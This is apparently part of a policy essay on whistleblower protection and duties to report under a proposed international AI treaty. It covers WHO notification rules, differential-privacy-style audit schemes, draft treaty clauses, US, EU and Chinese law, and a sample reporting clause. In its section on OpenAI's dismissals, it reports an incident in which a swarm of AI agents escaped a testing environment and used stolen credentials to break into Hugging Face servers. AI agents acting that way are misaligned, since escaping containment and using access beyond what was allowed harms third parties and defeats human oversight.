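Articles 9 and 10 set out the procedure, and WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces them with the latest changes. WHO first assesses an unofficial report on scientific grounds. Before acting on it, WHO must consult the government concerned and try to get its confirmation. The government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide whatever information it has. WHO then offers help, which can include supporting an on-site investigation. If the government declines and the risk is serious enough,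 WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries. The wording was "may" until the amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025.

Governments also have a reason to notify WHO before someone else does. Article 11 restricts how widely WHO can circulate information that a government has officially notified, but does not restrict unofficial reports about that country in the same way. A health ministry that expects a local doctor to talk may decide it is better off notifying WHO first.

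Even before the present rules, unofficial sources provided the first report of 71 per cent of the 246 outbreaks that WHO circulated to health officials between July 1997 and July 1999 (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000, *Rumors of disease in the global village*). Only two of the 246 later proved impossible to substantiate. WHO followed up another 69 events without circulating them, mostly because they were not important enough. Four of those were unsubstantiated and seven remained unresolved. However, staff had discarded most reports before trying to verify any, so these figures give little indication of how many of the original reports were false.

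For example, on 10 January 2025, sources inside Tanzania told WHO that six people in the Kagera region might have caught Marburg virus, which causes a severe and often fatal fever, and that five of them had died. WHO alerted other governments through a secure website on 13 January and published the news the next day (WHO, 2025). Tanzania's health minister then said that samples from the suspected cases had tested negative. On 20 January, the president declared an outbreak after a laboratory confirmed one case, while 25 other suspected cases tested negative.

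The in-country sources gave other governments a week's warning before the official announcement. WHO did not have to prove that the outbreak was real before telling those governments about suspected cases. A treaty inspectorate could likewise report suspected breaches before proving them, although an accusation of cheating would do more political damage than a warning about a possible outbreak.

Some governments do not answer when asked to verify a report. In the year to June 2021, the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office, asked countries in the Americas to verify 12 events it had learned about from the media. It received eight replies, half of them within a day and a half and the slowest after 28 days. The other four requests, sent between October and January, were still unanswered (PAHO, 2021). Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, complained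 in 2026 that WHO was still not publishing enough information about requests that governments had failed to answer within 24 hours.

A more basic problem for arms control is that "verification" under these rules means the government itself confirms what is happening, and WHO cannot send investigators without that government's consent. The Soviet Union could have answered a verification request about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak within 24 hours by blaming contaminated meat.

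The rules also do little to protect the person who reports. WHO has to share the information it receives with governments, and may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified". The rules do not stop a government from punishing a doctor who speaks out. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, later identified as COVID-19. A treaty on weapons or AI would need to keep sources confidential by default.

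### What an inspection gives away

Even if the inspectorate keeps reports perfectly confidential, an inspection may expose the reporter. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular engineer has reported a secret project. If inspectors come only when that engineer reports, their arrival raises the director's estimate to 100 per cent. If they instead come 50 per cent of the time after a report and 30 per cent of the time without one, their arrival raises the estimate only to about 16 per cent.

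Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, studied this problem as a game between an authority, a possible wrongdoer and a witness. The wrongdoer threatens to punish the witness if the authority intervenes. If the authority acts on every report and never acts without one, the wrongdoer has to carry out the threat only when the witness has talked. This makes the threat effective enough to keep the witness silent, and the authority learns nothing. To keep receiving information, the authority has to sometimes ignore a report and sometimes intervene without one.

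Some evidence suggests that people report abuse more freely when they can plausibly deny having done so. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh by phone. For some workers, the survey recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. A worker could therefore deny having complained, but researchers who knew the share could still estimate how many workers had really complained. When asked directly, 1.5 per cent of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8 per cent reported sexual harassment. With the random complaints as cover, the estimated rates were 290 and 271 per cent higher, at roughly 6 and 7 per cent. Reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45 per cent, from 9.9 to about 14 per cent.

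The experiment in J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* involved 2,245 workers. They answered a researcher's call about a supervisor, which is much less dangerous than approaching a foreign inspectorate about a state secret. A suspicious government might also punish everyone who could have talked.

### Adding noise to the count

In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) worked out how well random audits can protect whistleblowers from exposure. They had AI companies partly in mind, because employees may notice risks before regulators do. In their model, an auditor receives confidential reports about several organisations and chooses one organisation to audit at each step. The organisations see every choice and know the auditor's method, but do not see the reports.

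The definition compares two situations that are identical except that one report exists in the first and not in the second. Call the two sets of reports R and R′, and the auditor's method M. The method protects the report if, for every possible set A of audit histories:

Pr[M(R) ∈ A] ≤ Pr[M(R′) ∈ A] + δ

The same must hold with R and R′ swapped. The number δ, between 0 and 1, limits how much one report can change the probability of anything the organisation sees. Seeing the audits can therefore add at most δ/2 to the organisation's chance of guessing correctly whether someone filed the report. If δ is 0.1 and the organisation initially considers both possibilities equally likely, it can be right at most 55 per cent of the time. Protection weakens if the same person keeps reporting, and after five reports the limit rises to 75 per cent.

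Richter and Kusner proved that an auditor who picks an organisation at random most of the time, and otherwise audits the one with the most reports, can never do much better than one who always picks at random. A single report may put an organisation in first place, so to protect the reporter, the auditor can follow the reports only rarely. With 50 organisations, purely random audits miss the most-reported one 98 per cent of the time, and the mixed method still misses it at least 88 per cent of the time if δ is 0.1.

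One method adds random noise to the number of reports about each organisation. The auditor picks the organisation with the highest noisy total, then resets its count to zero and starts again with fresh noise. One extra report is hard to detect because the noise is much larger than one, but a large number of reports will still stand out. The noise grows very slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of audits.

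The auditor can reliably detect an organisation only if it has a large number of reports. For 50 organisations, a δ of 0.1 and counts that have run for 1,000 steps, the paper's formulas give the noise on each total a standard deviation of about 13 reports. If one organisation has 64 reports and the others have none, the auditor will miss it about 1 per cent of the time. The auditor will miss it about 42 per cent of the time if it has 32 reports, and about 93 per cent of the time if it has eight.

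Richter and Kusner's simulations gave similar results but used no data from real audits. In one simulation, the auditor received an average of about 11 reports before each audit, but an inspectorate looking for a secret project with 20 staff might receive one report in several years.

### The price of deniability

This conflict follows from the definition, so neither more inspections nor better mathematics can remove it. If one report can change the probability of any outcome by at most δ, it can raise the chance of an inspection by at most δ. With δ at 0.1, three reports about the same site can raise the chance of inspecting it by at most 30 percentage points, so the few genuine reports that Rotblat relied on might not lead to an investigation.

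The inspectorate can make up the difference only by inspecting more places that nobody has reported. Suppose it monitors 200 similar laboratories and wants a single report to give at least a 50 per cent chance of an inspection that year. With δ at 0.1, it must inspect each unreported laboratory with a probability of at least 40 per cent, or about 80 inspections a year even if nobody reports anything. If it accepts weaker protection and sets δ at 0.3, it needs about 40 inspections a year. These inspections may still deter cheating or find a violation that no one reported.

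A low δ does not guarantee good protection either. A rule that sent inspectors to a site one time in ten after a report, and never otherwise, would satisfy the definition with δ at 0.1. But whenever inspectors arrived, the organisation would be certain that someone had reported it. Richter and Kusner's method avoids this by also sending auditors to organisations with few or no reports.

The method also assumes that the auditor is trustworthy and that more reports justify more scrutiny. A government could exploit the second assumption by planting dozens of reports about harmless sites. An inspectorate would therefore need to screen reports before counting them, and probably give more weight to a detailed account from an insider than to a vague complaint. However, hiding a report that counted as much as ten ordinary ones would take ten times as much noise.

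Random selection works best as a cover for inspections of declared sites, such as registered laboratories and data centres, where a visit could be routine. It is much less convincing for an unmarked warehouse in a forest. Even at a declared site, inspectors who walk straight to the right locked room will reveal that someone told them about it, so they would need to search other rooms too. For a hidden site, the inspectorate might have to help the reporter leave the country before acting, or first find separate evidence, such as satellite images, that could explain the visit.

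## Could a duty to report work for AI researchers in open societies?

The main plans for an AI agreement encourage researchers to report violations but don't require them to. The most detailed reporting clause is Article X of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that Scher and three colleagues published in November 2025. Under it, employees, contractors, suppliers, public officials and anyone else with relevant information could report a violation that someone had committed, attempted or only planned.

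Governments would have to protect whistleblowers and their families from dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, imprisonment and travel bans. Any confidentiality agreement that blocked a report would be void. Other countries would offer asylum and safe travel documents. Punishing a whistleblower would itself break the treaty, so it could lead to sanctions.

Article X does not require anyone to report. It promises "incentives" but does not set out any payment. According to their notes, the drafters hesitated because other countries might see rewards as paying citizens to defect.

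A second version of *Article X* appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. This version has almost the same whistleblower provisions and also includes no duty to report. But it lets a majority of the treaty's executive council order a challenge inspection after a report. The November draft requires consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

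The November draft also includes a paragraph, missing from the website version of the article, under which the inspectorate would give the American and Chinese governments all the information it received, unfiltered. An American who reported a secret American project would therefore be reporting it to their own government too. Elsewhere, the draft allows the inspectorate to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but a detailed report can identify its author even without a name. The two rules conflict, so negotiators would have to exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule.

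Baker and colleagues envisage a more limited programme that would "enable and incentivize" staff to make narrow, non-public reports. These could cover hidden data centres or false declarations about known ones. Because the reports would be narrow and private, companies should be less afraid of losing trade secrets. Scher's catalogue of 28 methods recommends anonymous channels, strong incentives and asylum, also without a duty to report.

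The November draft comes closest to a duty to report when it covers researchers who make a discovery that turns out to be restricted research. Each government would set up a secure system for reporting these discoveries and pass the reports to the inspectorate, but would decide for itself whether researchers must use the system.

### Orders and signed statements

Two of Scher's other methods come closer to a duty. In one, leaders tell everyone under them that secret AI work is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. Scher's precedent is from May 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activities that might fall outside the agency's legal charter.

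The replies filled nearly 700 pages and covered break-ins, wiretaps and spying on American protesters. So a leader's order can produce reports even in an organisation that selects and trains people to keep secrets. However, the replies went to the director, and the public learned of the domestic spying only when the *New York Times* exposed it in December 1974. An order like Schlesinger's also depends on a leader who wants the answers.

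Scher's other method is to have at least five employees from different parts of an organisation regularly sign a statement that they know of no restricted research, under way or planned. It is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts and sets criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones.

Scher considers such statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A cheating company could choose five people who knew nothing. The inspectorate could make this harder by drawing the names at random. If 20 of a company's 500 employees know about a forbidden project, a random draw of five has about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With a new draw every quarter, the chance rises to about 81 per cent over two years.

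That is the chance that inspectors would question someone who knows the answer. The person could still lie, but signing a false statement would be a crime, and refusing to sign would give inspectors a reason to visit. This would not work for a secret government laboratory that had never been declared, because inspectors would have no staff list to draw from.

### What an AI employee may report today

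Current law gives some AI employees a right to report certain dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that develop the largest AI models. It protects employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53 itself. The largest of these companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

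The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most researchers and engineers. A risk also counts as "catastrophic" only if it could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An experiment that made AI training somewhat cheaper would rarely meet that test. Other Californian employees can use the state's general whistleblower law, but it mainly covers suspected breaches of existing law.

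SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. This duty is sensible for accidents that a company is willing to admit, but a duty on individuals matters most when the company is hiding something.

The European Union's protection is broader. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, with protection starting in August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and suppliers' staff as well as employees. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, and the EU's AI Office has had an anonymous online channel since November 2025. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason.

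But the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. It also exempts systems made exclusively for military or national security purposes. A secret experiment of the kind people would need to report under a research ban might therefore not break any rule in the act.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In May 2025 senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors who told regulators, Congress or their own managers about a serious danger, even if nobody had broken the law. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch urged Congress to expand it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while the risks that worry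 AI staff often involve no illegal act. Some lawmakers called for new AI rules in September after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned that the technology could escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026).

A treaty would solve part of this problem. Once a country had made restricted research illegal, an employee who reported it would be reporting a crime, and many existing protections would apply.

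### Reporting to an international body

Even then, the employee could safely report only to their own country's authorities. SB 53 names state and federal officials and the EU directive names authorities in Europe, but neither names an international inspectorate.

American trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016 it has protected people who confidentially give a trade secret to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not people who give one to a foreign official. Knowingly taking a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can bring up to 15 years in prison. Under the November draft, an American researcher would know that China would receive the report, so a prosecutor could argue that the researcher had committed this crime.

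Reporting a breach could also violate export law. American companies may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States. A report that included the design of a new AI chip might count as an illegal export.

A duty to report would be hardest to apply to classified work. Cleared employees can take some concerns to an inspector general or, by a set procedure, to the intelligence committees of Congress, but they cannot take them to foreigners. The EU directive leaves each country's secrecy laws in place. Article X would stop governments from prosecuting whistleblowers, but it explicitly cancels only contracts that hinder reporting. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention is clearer, because its duty to report would also override national security laws.

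National parliaments would have to write these exceptions into their own criminal law, since a researcher deciding whether to report will ask a lawyer what a local court would do. The exceptions could be narrow, because an inspectorate starting an investigation needs the address, the project's name, the dates and perhaps the number of chips, but rarely the forbidden algorithm itself. A reporting form with fields for those details and a warning not to attach code would reduce the danger to trade secrets and make it easier for governments to accept the channel.

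### What happens to people who speak

Surveys of AI researchers have covered their fears much more than their willingness to report an employer. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. Article X was drafted in the hope that such fears would lead people inside a secret project to expose it. In Evan's 1958 poll, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report, which gives that hope some support. But most researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance below 10 per cent, and a secret project would recruit from among them.

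Some staff will speak out when they can act together. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI kept their names secret. Two years later, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for a policy and accused nobody of wrongdoing, and the company's chief scientist signed too, so signing must have felt much safer than it had in 2024.

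Researchers who speak out alone can lose a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 13, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose nearly $2 million in shares by refusing. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI backed down because of press coverage, and the law gave him little help.

They also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders, and even courts, would find it very hard to establish the real reason in a case like this.

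### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The same difficulty arose on a larger scale around the end of September 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact.

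OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct, without giving details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR.

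Korbak did. He said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side at greater length in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was working out its policies as it went along. Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor AI models with people at other companies. He said that senior OpenAI staff supported this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

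Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

We cannot tell from these accounts who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. The case is also not clearly whistleblowing, since none of the three says they were dismissed for reporting a crime.

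The case is still informative about reporting. The two sides disagree about whether the rules on talking to outsiders were clear, and no law could settle the question. Although METR was there by invitation, SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with it, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. The November draft would place American and Chinese auditors inside some AI organisations, and employees would need to know exactly what they could tell the auditors. Otherwise, a company could invite auditors in and then dismiss employees for speaking to them too freely.

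The researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now "left guessing where the line is". A badly written duty to report could also leave people guessing, with the added risk of prosecution if they guessed wrong.

### A sample clause

A duty for open societies could read roughly as follows:

> 1. Anyone who works on research, computing, purchasing or security at a declared AI organisation must tell the inspectorate within 14 days of learning about an experiment that the organisation should have registered but did not, a group of AI chips that it should have declared but did not, a false entry in records kept for inspectors, or an instruction to hide any of these.
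>
> 2. Anyone may report any other suspected violation, or ask the inspectorate whether particular work is restricted. Asking pauses the 14 days until the inspectorate answers.
>
> 3. A person who knows these facts and deliberately withholds them may face a fine and a ban of up to five years from working at a declared organisation. Prison is only for those who falsify or destroy evidence. An honest mistake is not an offence.
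>
> 4. No contract, trade secret law or secrecy law prevents a report. An employer who punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. Prosecutors may not use a report, even a late one, against the person who made it unless that person knowingly lied.

The duty falls on people likely to recognise a violation, because evidence from child protection suggests that a duty on everyone adds little. It also concerns facts that they can check. Scher's catalogue includes a public-health style of research review, in which organisations register their plans with the inspectorate before they begin. An engineer would then only have to check whether an experiment was on the register, rather than judge whether it was too advanced.

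The last sentence of the clause lets people who have missed the deadline still come forward.

### Applying it to an ambiguous experiment

Suppose a researcher works at a company that builds AI for reading medical scans. A colleague shows her a new training method that reaches the same accuracy with 40 per cent less computing power. The colleague has tested it only on scans, but she suspects it would work on language models too.

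Under the November draft, medical AI research is allowed, but restricted research includes training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for highly capable general-purpose systems. A researcher whose colleague finds a method that cuts computation by 40 per cent does not know whether that reduction is dramatic, or whether the method would work on a larger model or on text. Her colleague may not know either. The inspectorate could also change the definition as the technology developed, so an experiment allowed in March might be restricted by June.

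If the law simply required her to report every violation, she would have to answer these questions correctly or risk punishment. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand, and they might strike down this one.

Under the sample clause, she would check the register. If the company had registered the work accurately, she would have no duty to report it, though she could still ask the inspectorate for a ruling. If the company had registered it as medical imaging and she found logs showing that her colleague had tried the method on a language model, the record would be false and she would have 14 days to report it. She would not have to prove that the method was dangerous.

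The clause has a serious gap, because if very small experiments did not need registering, a researcher would have no duty to report one, however important its result. Barnett's figures suggest that many important ideas need only a single server, so the clause could miss much of what a ban was meant to stop. Requiring researchers to register every small experiment would close the gap, but it would mean far more paperwork and monitoring for people doing harmless work. A reasonable compromise would be to require registration of all training research at organisations with experience of frontier models, and to rely on the right to report everywhere else.

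### What a duty would add to protection

A duty to report would override confidentiality agreements, but Article X would cancel them without forcing anyone to speak. Protecting people who report could also settle the trade secret and export problems without a duty. The case for a duty therefore has to rest on how it would affect people who are already free to report but still hesitate.

A duty to report gives researchers an excuse. A researcher who reports voluntarily has chosen to get colleagues into trouble, but one who is legally required to report can truthfully tell them that she had no choice and that they would have had to do the same. This could matter in a small field where people expect to work together again. The duty might also help her in a dispute over dismissal, since a judge would see that the law required the report her employer objected to.

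A duty to report also makes silence risky if someone enforces it. In an open society, enforcement is believable when a company is cheating, because prosecutors do not work for the company, and its emails and computer logs would show who knew. Enforcement is less believable when the government ordered the work. But governments in open societies change, and an engineer on a secret project might worry that the next one would prosecute. A government would also find it hard to repeal the duty quietly, and a public repeal would warn the other parties to the treaty.

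The strongest practical objection to a duty to report is that frightened people report too much. A researcher might think there is a 2 per cent chance that an experiment is restricted, and a 50 per cent chance that investigators would find out she had kept quiet about it. If a conviction would cost her $2 million in lost earnings, the expected cost of silence is $20,000. It would make sense for her to fill in a report form, even though she is 98 per cent sure nothing is wrong.

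Scher and his colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If each of them reported two such experiments a year, the inspectorate would receive 10,000 reports, of which about 200 would be true. The November draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Auditors already working inside the companies could check many of the reports, but they would have little time for anything else.

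Something like this has happened in British finance. Bank employees, lawyers and accountants can go to prison for up to five years if they fail to report a suspicion of money laundering. The National Crime Agency receives more than 850,000 reports a year, and in 2019 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, found that fear of prosecution was encouraging people to submit reports of little value. The sample clause tries to avoid this problem by covering only known facts, not suspicions, and by excusing honest mistakes, although a cautious company lawyer might still advise everyone to report everything.

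Self-incrimination is easier to deal with. The researchers most likely to know about a forbidden experiment are those who helped run it, and in the United States the government generally cannot force people to confess to crimes. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that a gambler could refuse to register for a gambling tax because registering would have exposed him to prosecution. The sample clause therefore stops prosecutors from using a person's report against them. Prosecutors could still use evidence they had found elsewhere, so the leader of a secret project could not escape all punishment by reporting it just before an inspection.

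The harm to permitted research is harder to limit. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. That reduction is the purpose of a ban, but a duty to report could also drive people away from medical imaging or robotics if they worried that a colleague would report an honest experiment. The inspectorate could reduce this fear by answering questions within days and publishing its rulings without names.

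Colleagues might also stop talking to each other. The researcher in the example learned of the new method only because her colleague showed it to her. If the colleague had known that the law could punish the researcher for staying silent, the colleague might have kept the method secret, and the inspectorate would have lost the insider it was relying on. Limiting the duty to unregistered work and false records would help, because people could safely discuss any experiment they had registered accurately. For anything less clear-cut, a protected right to report is the better choice.

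## Could a duty to report work for AI researchers in closed societies?

In a closed society, a researcher who exposes a secret project cannot count on help from courts, newspapers or opposition politicians. Melman doubted that his own system would work in the Soviet Union, and Rotblat acknowledged that most people thought the same about dictatorships in general.

Portnoy reviewed the pessimists' arguments in 1971. Even if a government repealed its secrecy laws, he wrote, there was probably no way to protect people from informal repression or from being shunned. The Soviet Communist Party's own disciplinary procedures took precedence over state law. Officials shared information so narrowly that even senior people often knew only part of what was happening, and the government severely restricted contact with foreigners.

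### Would an autocracy produce more reporters?

Ithiel de Sola Pool drew the opposite conclusion in Daedalus. He thought Soviet citizens would be at least as likely as people in a free country to help foreign inspectors, unless the government used "vigorous terror". Constant propaganda and control had made many of them distrust the authorities. They called the government "they" rather than "we", and some pushed unsigned notes into the hands of foreign visitors. Pool stressed that these people still loved their country, so they might expose a secret weapon without feeling like traitors.

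Bowen (1963) made a similar argument about scientists in *Soviet Research and Development*, which Portnoy quotes. He thought that some researchers in every country see themselves as members of a universal scientific community and make their own rules. A vast secret project would therefore include a few people who might reveal it, unless its staff were too frightened to talk or the government had chosen them for fanatical patriotism. He added that fanatics are not usually very creative, so they would be a poor choice for difficult research.

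Both arguments depend on large conditions. Pool assumed that people could talk to inspectors in confidence, which he expected the Soviet government to resist and call espionage. Bowen made an exception for intimidated staff, which in a police state could mean nearly everyone. The pessimists assume that the state can find out who talked, or at least that people believe it can.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A person's chance of reporting depends on whether they object to the project and whether they dare to act. Suppose 5 per cent of the staff in an open society object and one objector in five would report, so 1 per cent of the staff would report. In a closed society, 20 per cent might object, but if only one objector in 200 dared to report, that would be 0.1 per cent of the staff. With 100 people on the project, the chance of at least one report is 63 per cent in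 the open society and 10 per cent in the closed one. If a safe channel persuaded one objector in 20 to report, the chance in the closed society would also be 63 per cent.

The Soviet record suggests that fear was the main reason some insiders stayed silent, since Vil Mirzayanov and the Sverdlovsk pathologists spoke out as the state weakened or after it had gone. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became the country's best-known dissident and spent nearly seven years in internal exile, yet still considered himself bound for life by his promise to keep military secrets. A treaty that lawfully released him from that promise might have changed his mind, but his example shows that someone can hate a government's policies and still be unwilling to reveal its secrets.

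China has had at least one report of the kind Pool hoped for, although it was about a disease. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired military surgeon, told journalists that Beijing had far more cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory illness, than the government admitted. World Health Organization investigators were already in the city and visited military hospitals. On 20 April the government raised its count of confirmed cases in Beijing from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor.

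Jiang had outside inspectors nearby, and the leadership could blame its subordinates. It could not so easily blame them for an AI project it had ordered itself. The authorities also detained Jiang for several weeks the following year, after he asked them to reassess the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square.

Nobody has measured how many Chinese AI researchers would object to a secret project. Many are probably proud of their country's progress and would see the project as a defence against the United States. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work, so they may have fewer ties to the international community Bowen had in mind.

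### What Chinese law requires

China is the most important case because it is the main rival of the United States in AI, and an agreement without it would achieve little. Chinese law already gives citizens a duty to keep secrets and a duty to report, and both could conflict with a treaty.

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) requires every citizen to protect state secrets, which can include secrets of science and technology if a leak could harm the country's security or interests. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which compares the current text with earlier versions, lists other rules that would affect insiders. Organisations must restrict each secret to as few people as possible, and to named individuals where they can. People may not discuss state secrets in private conversations or letters. An inspectorate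 could not avoid the law by opening an office in Beijing, because the law restricts giving secrets to a foreign organisation's office inside China in the same way as sending them abroad.

In China, it is hard to know in advance what counts as a secret. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) describes a broad, ambiguous definition that gives officials wide discretion. The American National Counterintelligence and Security Center, whose job is to warn Americans about such risks, said the authorities could treat any document or data as relevant to national security under the counter-espionage law. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* gives a milder assessment, noting that the State Secrets Law's new provisions on "work secrets" mainly concern government staff. Even so, an engineer at a leading AI laboratory could not safely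 assume that a secret project fell outside the law.

The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) creates a more direct conflict. Its definition of espionage includes working with an overseas institution to illegally provide state secrets, or other material related to national security or interests. The institution need not be a spy agency, so the definition could cover a researcher who gave documents to a treaty inspectorate. Under China's criminal code, illegally giving state secrets to foreigners usually brings five to ten years in prison, and in the gravest cases life imprisonment or the death penalty. In April 2016 Chinese state television announced a death sentence for Huang Yu, a computer technician who had sold about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign intelligence service. Huang was a spy rather than a whistleblower, but his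 sentence might still deter people from contacting an inspectorate.

China also requires citizens who discover espionage to report it promptly to the state, and its secrecy law adds a duty to report actual or likely leaks. If an engineer in Hangzhou told a colleague that she was about to inform the inspectorate about an undeclared group of AI chips, these laws would probably require him to report her, even though a treaty duty would require him to report the chips too.

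China already has much of the reporting system Melman wanted, but the reports go to the state. The Counterespionage Law provides for public telephone numbers, mailboxes and online platforms, and it promises informants confidentiality, protection and rewards. Since 2022 the Ministry of State Security has offered at least 100,000 yuan, then about $15,000, for the most valuable reports.

On paper, China could remove the conflict fairly easily. The Counterespionage Law applies to illegally providing secrets, and officials can change which facts are secret. The government could declare that the locations of AI data centres, the number of chips in them and the existence of unregistered experiments are never state secrets, and that anyone may report them to the inspectorate. Rules in force since September 2024 require bodies that can classify information to list their secrets, according to China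 Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024), so officials could start by checking those lists.

The exemption faces two difficulties. It would have to bind the armed forces as well, because the Central Military Commission decides what counts as a military secret, and people would have to trust it. Pool's idea of getting leaders to repeat the message in public could help a little, and China's official *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, already lists the loss of human control among AI's risks. But a researcher would probably want to see several people report safely before trusting what leaders say.

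### Reporting companies, but not the state

China also encourages people to report companies that break the law. Rules issued in 2021 by the market regulator and the finance ministry offer up to 1 million yuan for reports of serious violations in areas such as food, medicines and dangerous equipment. Local authorities can pay company insiders at a higher rate.

Some Chinese rules on AI and computer security work in a similar way. Since 2023, users of generative AI services have had the right to report unlawful services to the authorities. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. These reports go to government agencies, which decide what to do with them.

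A duty to report could work in China if a private company were hiding restricted AI research from the government. The government would want to know, prosecutors would have a reason to enforce the duty, and engineers could report the research without contacting foreigners. A national agency could then pass the reports on to the inspectorate. This would be useful because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek do much of China's leading AI research and may have commercial reasons to cheat. But the same agency could suppress any report about a project the state had ordered.

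### Permission to leave

An engineer who is afraid to report at home might do so on a trip abroad. This has become harder in China. On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for foreign travel. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

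The restrictions seem to have grown in stages. DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports in March 2025, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* reports that officials were also warning AI entrepreneurs that month not to visit the United States. The officials feared that researchers might leak technical information or that foreign governments might detain executives as bargaining chips.

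The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that China has long applied such controls to sensitive researchers and the heads of state-owned companies, and is now extending them to private firms. Investment rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad.

*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) describes the aim of the travel restrictions as protecting trade secrets from the United States. The restrictions would take away one of researchers' safest opportunities to report a breach, a trip abroad, but they are not evidence that China would cheat on an AI treaty.

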